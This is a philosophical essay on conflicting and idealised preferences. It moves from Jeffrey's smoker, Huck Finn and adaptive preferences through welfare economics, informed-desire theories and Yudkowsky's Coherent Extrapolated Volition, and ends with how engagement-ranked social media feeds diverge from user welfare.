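Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking but wishes he didn't. As before, his utilities are 3 for abstaining without a craving, 2 for smoking with a craving and 1 for abstaining with a craving. He has a craving now, and a friend offers him a cigarette.

One answer is that the smoker's second-order preference overrides his first-order one, so he should refuse. Alfred Mele has suggested a decision theory that works this way. Christine Korsgaard goes further and holds that a preference gives someone no reason to act unless she endorses it on reflection. But the smoker wants to be a man who would rather abstain, and after refusing this cigarette he would still rather have smoked. He has moved from an outcome he values at 2 to one he values at 1, and he may be no closer to the one he values at 3. This answer also gives authority to second-order preferences formed on a whim,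 which Frankfurt allowed people can have. Someone who idly wished that he preferred spending to saving would then have to start spending.

Perhaps the second-order preference only adds some weight to abstaining. If the weight is w, the smoker compares 1 + w for abstaining with 2 for smoking, and should abstain when w is more than 1. A second-order preference that is just a whim could then have a tiny w. But if he wants to prefer abstaining because smoking damages his lungs, he presumably took his lungs into account when he gave smoking a 2, and adding w counts them twice.

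Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, models people as caring about the act of choosing as well as the outcome, which suggests that w could measure the value they place on the act. A smoker might value willingly giving up a cigarette for his health more than willingly giving up his health for a cigarette. Refusing a cigarette would then be worth something to him that finding the shop closed would not. This avoids the double counting, but only by adding another thing he cares about, and it is hard to see why that thing needs special authority.

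On the third answer, the second-order preference has no special standing when he decides whether to smoke. It matters only for actions that would change his preferences or keep them as they are. Each time someone offered him a cigarette, a treatment that removed the craving would move him from an outcome worth 2 to one worth 3, so the treatment would be worth up to one unit per offer. His wish to be different is then one preference among others in a single ranking of outcomes, where each outcome includes what he would want in it. This fits Watson's complaint that higher-order desires are only more desires.

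The third answer seems the best, and it is less permissive than it sounds. If refusing ten cigarettes in a row would end the craving, the smoker would lose ten units by refusing and regain them over the next ten offers. He should then refuse, as the first answer implies, but because refusing will change his later desires. A smoker with a week to live doesn't have this reason to refuse. If second-order preferences always override first-order ones, he should still spend the week craving cigarettes and turning them down, which is hard to believe.

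### The case for the endorsed side

The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting not to want one, and concluding that he should give up the second desire because it was spoiling his fun. His considered judgment favors his first-order desire for the car. So if endorsed values deserve authority, it can't be because they are higher-order desires.

Endorsed desires often last longer than the desires that compete with them, which is a reason to favour them. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break and, once it ends, prefers to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops, especially if she can do it without paying for a commitment device. Her preference for a second episode may last a few minutes, while she prefers stopping both before the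 break and after it. But the endorsed desire isn't always the more stable one. An addict's craving can persist for years after his last dose, while his resolve to stay clean comes and goes.

People have also usually thought about what they endorse and can defend it. The sleeper can explain that she wants rest so that she can work well tomorrow. If she learned she had tomorrow off, she might happily stay up. Her desire for another video is much less open to argument, since it can persist even after she agrees that the last three were dull. Responsiveness to reasons seems a better basis for a desire's authority than its age or order.

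Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, doubts that Watson has justified this conclusion. His definition of values appeals to a "defensible" life, and Piper replies that calling an end defensible doesn't make it so. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could calmly call it part of a defensible life. In the same book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper adds that if people have two independent sources of motivation, it remains open which one a given person identifies with and which one she should identify with. The sleeper, for example, might regard her appetites as her real self and her principles as coming from her mother.

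Responsiveness to reasons partly answers Piper, because it would appeal even to someone who hadn't already sided with her principles. But it favours endorsed values only when they respond to reasons better than the desires they oppose.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy of 13 or 14 who drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone he grew up with, that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't, and he says, "He's white." He goes back to the raft ashamed of his weakness.

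When Huck Finn can't bring himself to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, he does the right thing against his own best judgment. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, calls this *inverse akrasia*. Jonathan Bennett had read the scene as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Arpaly thinks that if Huck were merely soft-hearted, in the way that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he would have done right by luck. On her reading, he has spent his journey with someone who shares his language, superstitions and ignorance, and has come to see Jim as a person without ever putting the thought into words. He can't turn Jim in because Jim is a person, which is also why turning him in would be wrong, so he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one.

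She pairs him with an invented extremist, Ron, who thinks killing people is generally fine but killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He follows his endorsed judgment and behaves correctly, but Arpaly gives him no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

Both cases concern moral praise, and an action can be admirable without being rational. Arpaly discusses rationality separately in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. She writes that someone can be "significantly irrational" in following her best judgment, when acting against it would make her only trivially so. The passage is reproduced in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post about the book. Suppose a man misreads an article about diets and decides he must fast for three weeks. On the fourth day he eats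 a sandwich and despises himself for it. He acted against his own judgment, but continuing the fast would have been more unreasonable.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the end of the novel undermines both Bennett's reading and Arpaly's. After slave hunters capture Jim, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him from the cabin where he is held, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape from one of Tom's adventure novels. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck raises practical objections to Tom's plans but shows no concern for Jim's suffering. Even on the raft, he felt sorrier for the man who owned Jim's children than for the children. Clarke doubts that Huck ever sees Jim as a person, and concludes instead that people need conscious deliberation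 to overcome bad moral assumptions.

This is a strong objection to Huck as an example, but not to the possibility he illustrates. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly says that readers who reject her view of Huck's motives can still agree that he would deserve credit if she were right about them. She also gives a more ordinary case, in which Ted thinks drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis because he correctly believes it will help her relax and talk. Ted's concern for her well-being is better than his theory of morality.

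Clarke's point still matters for how far anyone should rely on such responses. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides that trying to do right is too much trouble and that in future he will do whatever "come handiest". His good response on the river never becomes a principle he could apply later, and when Tom is in charge, the handiest course is a cruel one. Arpaly's view is also hard to use as advice. Huck could not have used it on the river, because he didn't know that his judgment was at fault. A smoker who lights up against his better judgment might wrongly believe that he, like Huck, is right to ignore it.

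### Where endorsements come from

Huck sincerely endorses the conscience he got from a slave-owning society. Watson could set aside the woman's aversion to divorce only because she no longer sees any justification for it, but Huck thinks his conscience is justified.

Narrow options can shape what people want as well. Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Even if the fox stopped wanting the grapes without misjudging their taste, his contentment would be poor evidence that he lost nothing by going without, because he would want them again if he could reach them. Elster therefore asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if the society's limits have already shaped those wants. Unlike the fox, who doesn't know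 why his desires have changed, Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want only what they can have.

Nussbaum, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She has described village women who put up with having no clean water. After a consciousness-raising programme they were much less satisfied, and they pressed the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. One reply is that nobody had deformed these women's preferences, because they would have chosen clean water all along and lacked only information about how to get it. An observer could not easily tell which account was true, because either way the women would have said little about water before the programme. Nussbaum tries to limit the paternalism in her view by asking governments to give people the *capability* to live in certain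 ways and let people choose whether to do so.

Adaptation can also change what a person endorses without changing what she desires. A woman may long to study but be ashamed of it because she was taught that a good wife has no such ambitions. She wants to study and wants not to want it. If second-order preferences always override first-order ones, she should give up the idea. Here, as with Huck, the desire she disowns seems the better guide.

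One proposed test is whether a person would endorse an adapted preference on reflection. This works well for an injured runner who takes up gardening, knows exactly why he did, and is glad of it. It works less well for the ashamed wife, because she would judge her preference by the same standards that made her ashamed. The test leaves open whether more knowledge would free her from those standards.

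### Wanting to, or thinking one should

Shame also makes it hard to know whether someone has a second-order preference at all. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want these" may mean it. Or he may only think he ought to wish it, or be repeating what smokers tell their doctors.

In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that forming second-order preferences requires an ability to "decouple", which means holding a representation of one's own preferences apart from the preferences themselves. A smoker, for example, has to picture a version of himself who would rather abstain and compare it with himself as he is. He can then aim for *rational integration*, or consistency between his first-order and second-order preferences. But being able to make the comparison doesn't give him a motive to make it. To explain that motive, Stanovich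 turns to Velleman, who thinks people have a desire to act in accordance with reasons.

Integration doesn't settle which preference should give way, because the smoker would be just as consistent if he stopped minding his habit as if he lost his taste for cigarettes. The ability to decouple also doesn't guarantee that what he constructs is a preference. Readers of Stanovich have asked how to distinguish a real preference for not wanting to smoke from the belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. One suggestion was to ask whether smoking *is* bad, and whether people with a given preference tend to do well. That is sensible advice for a smoker, but "bad" and "do well" depend on values, as the same discussion noted. The answers also wouldn't show whether he has the preference, since smoking could be terrible for him and he could still have no wish to lose the desire.

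A more direct test would be to offer him, in private, a free and harmless pill that would remove the craving for good. If he really wants to be rid of it, we would expect him to take the pill. If he only thinks he ought to want that, he might put it off, or take it only when his wife is watching. The test isn't perfect, because a dutiful man might take the pill with regret, and a man who wanted to quit might insist on using willpower. Real offers are even harder to interpret, as the gym members who took contradictory contracts showed.

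### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists face the same dispute when they measure welfare. They traditionally assumed that people have consistent preferences and are better off when those preferences are satisfied, which leaves no obvious measure for people whose choices conflict. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) begins with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein recommend that she arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they mean what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, rather than what they actually choose.

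Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to welfare, such as where the cake stands. If someone chooses one option over another whatever the ancillary conditions, the planner ranks it higher for her. If her choice varies with them, the planner discards any "suspect" choices, made in conditions that impaired her ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her plans. If the remaining choices still conflict, the planner can't tell which option is better for her.

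An experiment with coffee mugs shows how ambiguous a person's preferences can remain. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 to give it up. Suppose one person had both valuations. Whether she was choosing or selling, she would prefer the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug. For any amount between $3.12 and $7.12, she would take the money if she was choosing but keep the mug if she already owned it, and neither situation obviously impairs her thinking.

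Discarding suspect choices can also require deciding what counts as impairment. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack to receive a week later. More of them picked unhealthy snacks when asked in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than when asked after lunch. A planner could say hunger distorted the afternoon choices. But if the snack was due in the late afternoon, the people who had just eaten might instead have misjudged what they would want.

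Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach wrongly treats each person as a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that correcting the faults would reveal what the inner chooser prefers. Their example is Joe, who picks cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose this doesn't settle which is better, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. He would break no principle of reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so the director could not use them to find out what Joe "really" prefers.

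If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and Infante and colleagues see no sense in which that ranking was already latent in Joe. They make a similar point about Savage, who changed his answer to Allais's problem after seeing the gambles in a table. In their view, he had found another inclination and reasonably let it decide his answer, but this didn't show that it had been his true preference all along. They accept that some choices are simply mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

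The argument is strongest for choices like Joe's, where the person has no view for the display to distort. The sleeper does have a view about her late nights, and a SuperReasoner with her values might well go to bed. But the condition of "complete self-control" assumes that a person's judgment ought to control her other desires, so it is less neutral than it looks. Huck would have handed Jim over if he had had complete self-control and kept his beliefs about slavery.

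Hausman also favours "purifying" preferences of mistakes before using them to measure welfare, though he has reservations about nudging people. He replied that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had conflated his view with that of the behavioural economists. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a fuller defence, based on a distinction between *procedural* rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, and *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are those she would have with coherent attitudes, an economist can talk about them without supposing that an agent inside her already holds them.

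This seems to remove the inner chooser, but there may be many ways to make a person's attitudes coherent. For example, Savage could have changed either of his two answers, and the sleeper could either go to bed at eleven or stop minding that she doesn't.

Infante and colleagues suggest two more modest approaches. One, which Sugden has developed, is to value people's opportunity to choose without claiming to know the preferences behind their choices. That doesn't help a doctor who has to pick a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. For her they recommend *regularisation*, which means fitting a consistent ranking to the answers so that she can decide, without claiming that the patient held that ranking all along. Someone planning the sleeper's evenings could do the same. He would have to decide how to weigh what she says at lunchtime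 against what she does at midnight, and he could not claim that the decision was hers.

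## Would more knowledge and reflection settle what a person values?

*Idealisation* means defining what a person values as what she would want under improved conditions, such as being better informed and thinking more clearly. A planner who has to weigh what the sleeper says at lunchtime against what she does at midnight might prefer to let her do the weighing. She can't do it reliably as she is, but perhaps an idealised version of her could. This approach is appealing because it allows for people being wrong about their own values without substituting someone else's.

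The sleeper already knows most of the relevant facts about late nights, so someone who knows less is a better test case. Suppose a graduate has to choose between working at a law firm and playing the clarinet in an orchestra. She loves music, wants to be useful, and is afraid of being poor, partly because her parents always told her that musicians starve. Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Smith would each improve her in a different way before asking what she wants.

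### Four improved graduates

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. Sennett describes Brandt's test for rational desires, *cognitive psychotherapy*, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant available facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

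The graduate would repeatedly go over what orchestral players earn. If her fear rests only on her parents' stories, it should fade. The treatment affects only the desires that facts can change. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so early and firmly that no facts will change them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that, on this view, an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends has a rational desire to drink. He suggests a third category, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. That seems right, because if the graduate's dread of poverty survived the treatment, this would show that it didn't depend on a mistake about salaries, but not that she should act on it.

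Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a person who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and who reasons without error about how to achieve her goals. He then asks what this informed self would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

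*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) notes that asking for advice is meant to avoid an error that arises when the improved conditions change the desire being assessed. A graduate who knew everything would not want to spend a trial summer with the orchestra, because she would already know how it would go. The actual graduate might learn a great deal from that summer, and her adviser can want it for her. The adviser knows more and reasons better than the graduate, but her concerns differ only as far as the added knowledge has changed them.

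Lewis thinks that valuing something is desiring to desire it, and his ideal condition for doing so is to have imagined the thing as fully as possible. The graduate would imagine thirty years of clients and contracts in as much detail as she could, then thirty years of rehearsals and touring, and see what she wanted to want. This would improve her imagination without changing her temperament. She might still be undecided, because she could end up wanting to want both lives, and then both would be values. Lewis does not claim that any rational creature would agree with her. He denies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

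Smith lets deliberation change more of what a person desires. In his part of the symposium with Lewis, he defines the right action as the one a person would desire to do if she deliberated by valid principles of reason. One such principle, he suggests, is that an act that would relieve someone's pain is to that extent desirable. A person who cared nothing for other people's pain would have to acquire a new desire. Smith therefore holds fixed the principles rather than her existing desires, and the principles are the same for every rational creature.

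If the law firm represents injured people who can't afford treatment, Smith's principle favours law, whatever the graduate feels. The principle may not apply to playing the clarinet. Smith contrasts caring about justice with the devotion of the people who defended Leningrad in the Second World War. They loved their city because they grew up there, and they had no reason to think a Berliner was mistaken to love Berlin. The graduate's love of music may be like that, rationally permitted but not required.

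Smith notes that he analyses moral rightness while Lewis analyses value in general, so their theories need not compete. But they disagree about whether reason could guarantee agreement. Lewis thought that calling a disposition to value the right things part of "rationality" would only be relabelling it. Smith offers his principle to show what a requirement of reason would look like, but concedes that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, he says, either every claim that an action is right is strictly false, or people must settle for a more modest idea of rightness.

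### Can one mind compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An informed self can settle which life is best for someone only if she knows what each of them would be like to live.
2. Some of this knowledge comes only from living the life in question.
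3. Nobody could live all the lives and then compare them accurately from one point of view.

The third premise needs the most defence. Suppose the informed graduate lives the lives one after another. If she starts at the law firm after thirty years in an orchestra, she won't experience the work the way a lawyer who has never played professionally would. That lawyer may be content partly because she doesn't know what she has missed. Suppose instead that the graduate forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She then remembers thinking that music was self-indulgent when she was a lawyer, and that law was dull when she was a musician. She would need another standpoint to choose between these opinions, and it isn't clear where she would get one. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role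 in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a related doubt about personality. How people respond to information depends on their personality, and in some of the lives open to the graduate she becomes bolder or more cynical. Her informed self must have some personality, but with her present one she may be unable to appreciate the lives of the people she could become, and with all their traits she would have to be both shy and bold.

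Rosati also asks why the graduate should defer to someone who has become a different kind of person by learning so much. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, basing a person's good on her desires is appealing because the standard for judging her life shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks no single theory can satisfy both intuitions behind the approach, which are that a person's good must be able to motivate her and that she would judge it best if she knew everything.

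Sobel's third premise requires a lot of accuracy. People can usually say which of two ice creams they prefer, even though they can't taste both at once or taste the second as if they had never had the first. A rough comparison might be enough for lives that differ greatly. Murphy also observes that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape these criticisms. Brandt's theory already has such a condition because, as Rosati notes, it requires only available information.

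Asking for advice helps more with Rosati's objection than with Sobel's. A teacher can see that a pupil would flourish in a job the teacher would hate, and Railton's adviser could similarly recommend the orchestra without having the temperament for it. But the adviser still has to know what the orchestra would be like for the graduate, and Sobel doubts she could combine that knowledge with everything else she has to know.

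Murphy himself would drop the improved conditions altogether. This sounds too permissive if the graduate wants to join a law firm that, unknown to her, is about to collapse. One could answer that she wanted to join the firm only as a means to a secure career, and was mistaken in thinking it would give her one. This answer handles many ordinary errors without imagining what a better-informed version of her would want, but it helps less when she is wrong about what a secure career would be like.

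### The same facts, differently told

Brandt assumes that a person who pictures the facts vividly enough will respond to the facts themselves. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that different presentations of the same facts can move a person differently. The graduate could learn about orchestral life from a table of salaries, a film of a packed concert hall or a bassoonist's diary, and all three could be accurate. If each leaves her with different desires, Brandt needs to say which presentation counts, and facts and logic alone don't seem to single one out. Velleman discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. His answer might depend on whether he pictures the beach or the traffic. He could picture both, but he would still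 have to decide how long to dwell on each.

What a person values could also depend on the order in which she learns things. Someone who updates her beliefs by conditionalisation ends up with the same probabilities whichever of two facts she learns first, but desires need not work this way. The graduate could learn the same things about the orchestra and the firm in either order and end up with different desires. If she first follows the orchestra for a season, she may come to care so much about ensemble playing that the firm's files bore her. If she first reads the files, she may come to care about the clients and find the orchestra frivolous.

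A natural reply is to count only the preferences that stay the same under every reasonable order and presentation. Decision theorists treat incomplete rankings in much the same way. Every informed version of the graduate might prefer both law and music to a telesales job, but they might disagree about whether law is better than music. Idealisation would then settle some of her values and leave others open, as people who think some careers can't be ranked against each other would expect. This reply still needs a standard for which orders and presentations are reasonable.

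David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that values depend on attitudes should idealise those attitudes. We have good reason to check a watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if the graduate's attitudes make a career good for her, it is unclear what improving them would correct.

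One answer is that attitudes are about something. If the graduate thinks lawyers spend their days in court, her enthusiasm isn't really for the job she has been offered. This justifies correcting her picture of the two careers, which is most of what Brandt, Railton and Lewis propose. It is much harder to justify giving her a new temperament or new concerns this way. Smith can give a different answer. He thinks valid principles of reason would hold whatever she wanted, so her desires could fail to match them.

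### When the choice changes the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main real example is having a child, and her best-known imaginary one is becoming a vampire. A person can't assign a utility to the outcome beforehand because she doesn't know what it would be like. She will also judge it afterward by different preferences.

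A career can do this too. Suppose the graduate's utilities would be as follows:

| When she judges | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 5 |
| After ten years in law | 8 | 3 |
| After ten years in music | 2 | 9 |

She would be glad of either choice once she had made it, but for now she slightly favours law. The 8 and the 9 come from different scales, so comparing them can't justify recommending music. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard for the view that comparing utilities at different points in one life is as problematic as comparing them between people. An adviser who knew the whole table would still have to choose which row to base the advice on.

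Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. The graduate could also ask lawyers and clarinettists how their lives turned out. Since people often forecast their own feelings badly, these reports might be a better guide than her imagination. But as with adaptive preferences, the lawyers and clarinettists have already changed to suit their lives, and Paul thinks that relying on their reports means giving up on choosing from one's own point of view.

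The opposite pattern, in which a person would prefer whichever option she didn't choose, is worse. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer being unmarried if she married, and being married if she didn't. Bykvist argues that this can lead to incoherence, not just indecision, if preferences determine what is *better* for a person while desires determine what is *good* for her.

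### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to the whole of humanity. He was looking for something that a superintelligent AI could safely aim at, and he distrusted any list of moral principles that its programmers might write. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that the AI should work out humanity's volition and act on it. His definition has eight clauses:

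- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *Thought faster.* This covers what people would conclude with more time to think, and also what they would conclude if they were cleverer.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would be horrified once he was, his volition doesn't include the killing.
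- *Had grown up farther together.* People change through argument and company, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI should act on strong agreement and take account of strong opposition.
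- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Only the desires that people would want counted should count.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure may rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

The third clause gives second-order desires a central role. It also supplies the standard of "better" that Bensinger's definition of values needed, by taking it from each person's own wish to improve. Yudkowsky sees that this could become circular, and remarks that nobody can ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier". But one can first ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then use their answer.

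A single person's volition may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls *spread*, or may contradict itself, which he calls *muddle*. His example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't, much like Bykvist's reluctant spouse. Different people's volitions may also conflict. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises the proposal as finding the desires that converge, but Yudkowsky doesn't require unanimity, and a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

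His original rules also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

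Within days Yudkowsky began to doubt the rules on how much agreement to require. If a procedure starts by requiring compromise, people may never agree enough to remove that requirement. He therefore came to see those rules as features of a pleasant world that people might choose to live in, and wanted the starting procedure to let a strong enough majority rewrite it entirely.

This makes another of Yudkowsky's worries more serious. Perhaps only 20% of people would become kind, however far the AI extrapolated them, and the other 80% would vote to exclude that 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" and still refuses to write in a bill of rights, because he expects to get some of the rights wrong. The most he would allow is a *Last Judge*, someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. But he expects that even a good future would contain something horrifying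 to people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800, so a judge who recoiled from the outcome might be reacting to either a disaster or moral progress.

The objections to idealising one person apply here too, because the AI would have to extrapolate each individual in at least some detail. The problem of order may be worse for a group, since people who grow up together influence one another at every step. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and is content with any result that gives people a nice place to live. A critic could reply that the procedure was supposed to work out what counts as "nice".

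Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories that define value by people's dispositions. If Smith is right about principles of reason, informed people should at least agree about what is morally right. Otherwise, how much they would agree on is an empirical question that nobody has a way to test. Leaving options open where people's wishes diverge is sensible, but it could leave most of what people argue about unresolved.

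Yudkowsky does not recommend extrapolation to people who want to help their friends. He thinks humans are too bad at it, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good", to go beyond what the friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. By this rule, a friend could tell the sleeper she will be tired tomorrow, but if she has considered that and still wants her hour of videos, he should let her watch them.

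## What happens when a system takes behaviour as the measure of what people want?

A friend can ask the sleeper whether she really wants another hour of videos, but the app usually has only a record of what she watched. Social media feeds rely on *recommender systems*, programs that choose which posts to show each person and in what order. These systems mainly predict *engagement*, such as whether she will click, like, reply or keep watching. A company that ranks posts by these predictions treats her revealed preference as the measure of what she wants.

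Suppose a company tests two feeds on a user. Feed A keeps her watching for 60 minutes, and afterwards she rates it 3 out of 10. Feed B keeps her watching for 25 minutes, and she rates it 8. A system that maximises viewing time will choose feed A. If the company never asks for ratings, it will have only the viewing times, and feed A will look like a success.

Real feeds are less crude than this. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a post loses points if it is probably clickbait. But most of the score still comes from predictions about what people will do.

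### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company could end up with something like feed A even if it cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gains v on average from each item until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Every item also means giving up W, the value the user could have gained by doing something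 else.

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items. She then watches another p/(1 − p) before her reflective self gets a chance to leave. So if she uses the app at all,

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

Suppose each video lasts five minutes, q is 0.8, v is 3 and W is 1. The sleeper wants five videos on average and gains 2 from each, but loses 1 on every video after that.

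| Moreishness (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Minutes | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.875 | 5 | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 70 | 1 |
| 0.92 | stays away | none | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, she watches for longer and gets less out of it. Her viewing time peaks at 75 minutes, when her welfare is exactly zero. If the videos become any more moreish, she is better off never opening the app. The company would see her viewing time climb steadily and then collapse.

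Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because it may also be better content. If v were 3 + 0.8p, her welfare would rise from 10 to 11 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall to 9.2 at p = 0.8. Engagement would be a good guide to her welfare only at lower values of p.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another the company could have offered, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or hold her interest for more items while giving her less from each. The second can happen even when p is 0 and she never acts on impulse. Suppose she wants to mend a tap. A two-part guide worth 6 per video gives her a welfare of 10, while a ten-part guide worth 1.5 per video gives her 5. She watches all ten parts deliberately, because she needs them to mend the tap.

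If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. But the company can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest interrupting the feed with breaks. If many people leave as soon as a break comes, they were probably staying on impulse. The company could also check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer.

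That second check relies on users knowing what the app does to them. In the model, they stay away once using the app would make them worse off. But the phone-use experiments found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and someone who expects to watch six videos and watches sixteen may keep coming back even though it makes them worse off. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. That seems reasonable for late-night videos, but not for someone like Huck Finn.

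### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a real feed diverges from what people say they want. The study followed 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order. Participants then read all the tweets, shuffled together, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

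The tweets Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with tweets in chronological order.

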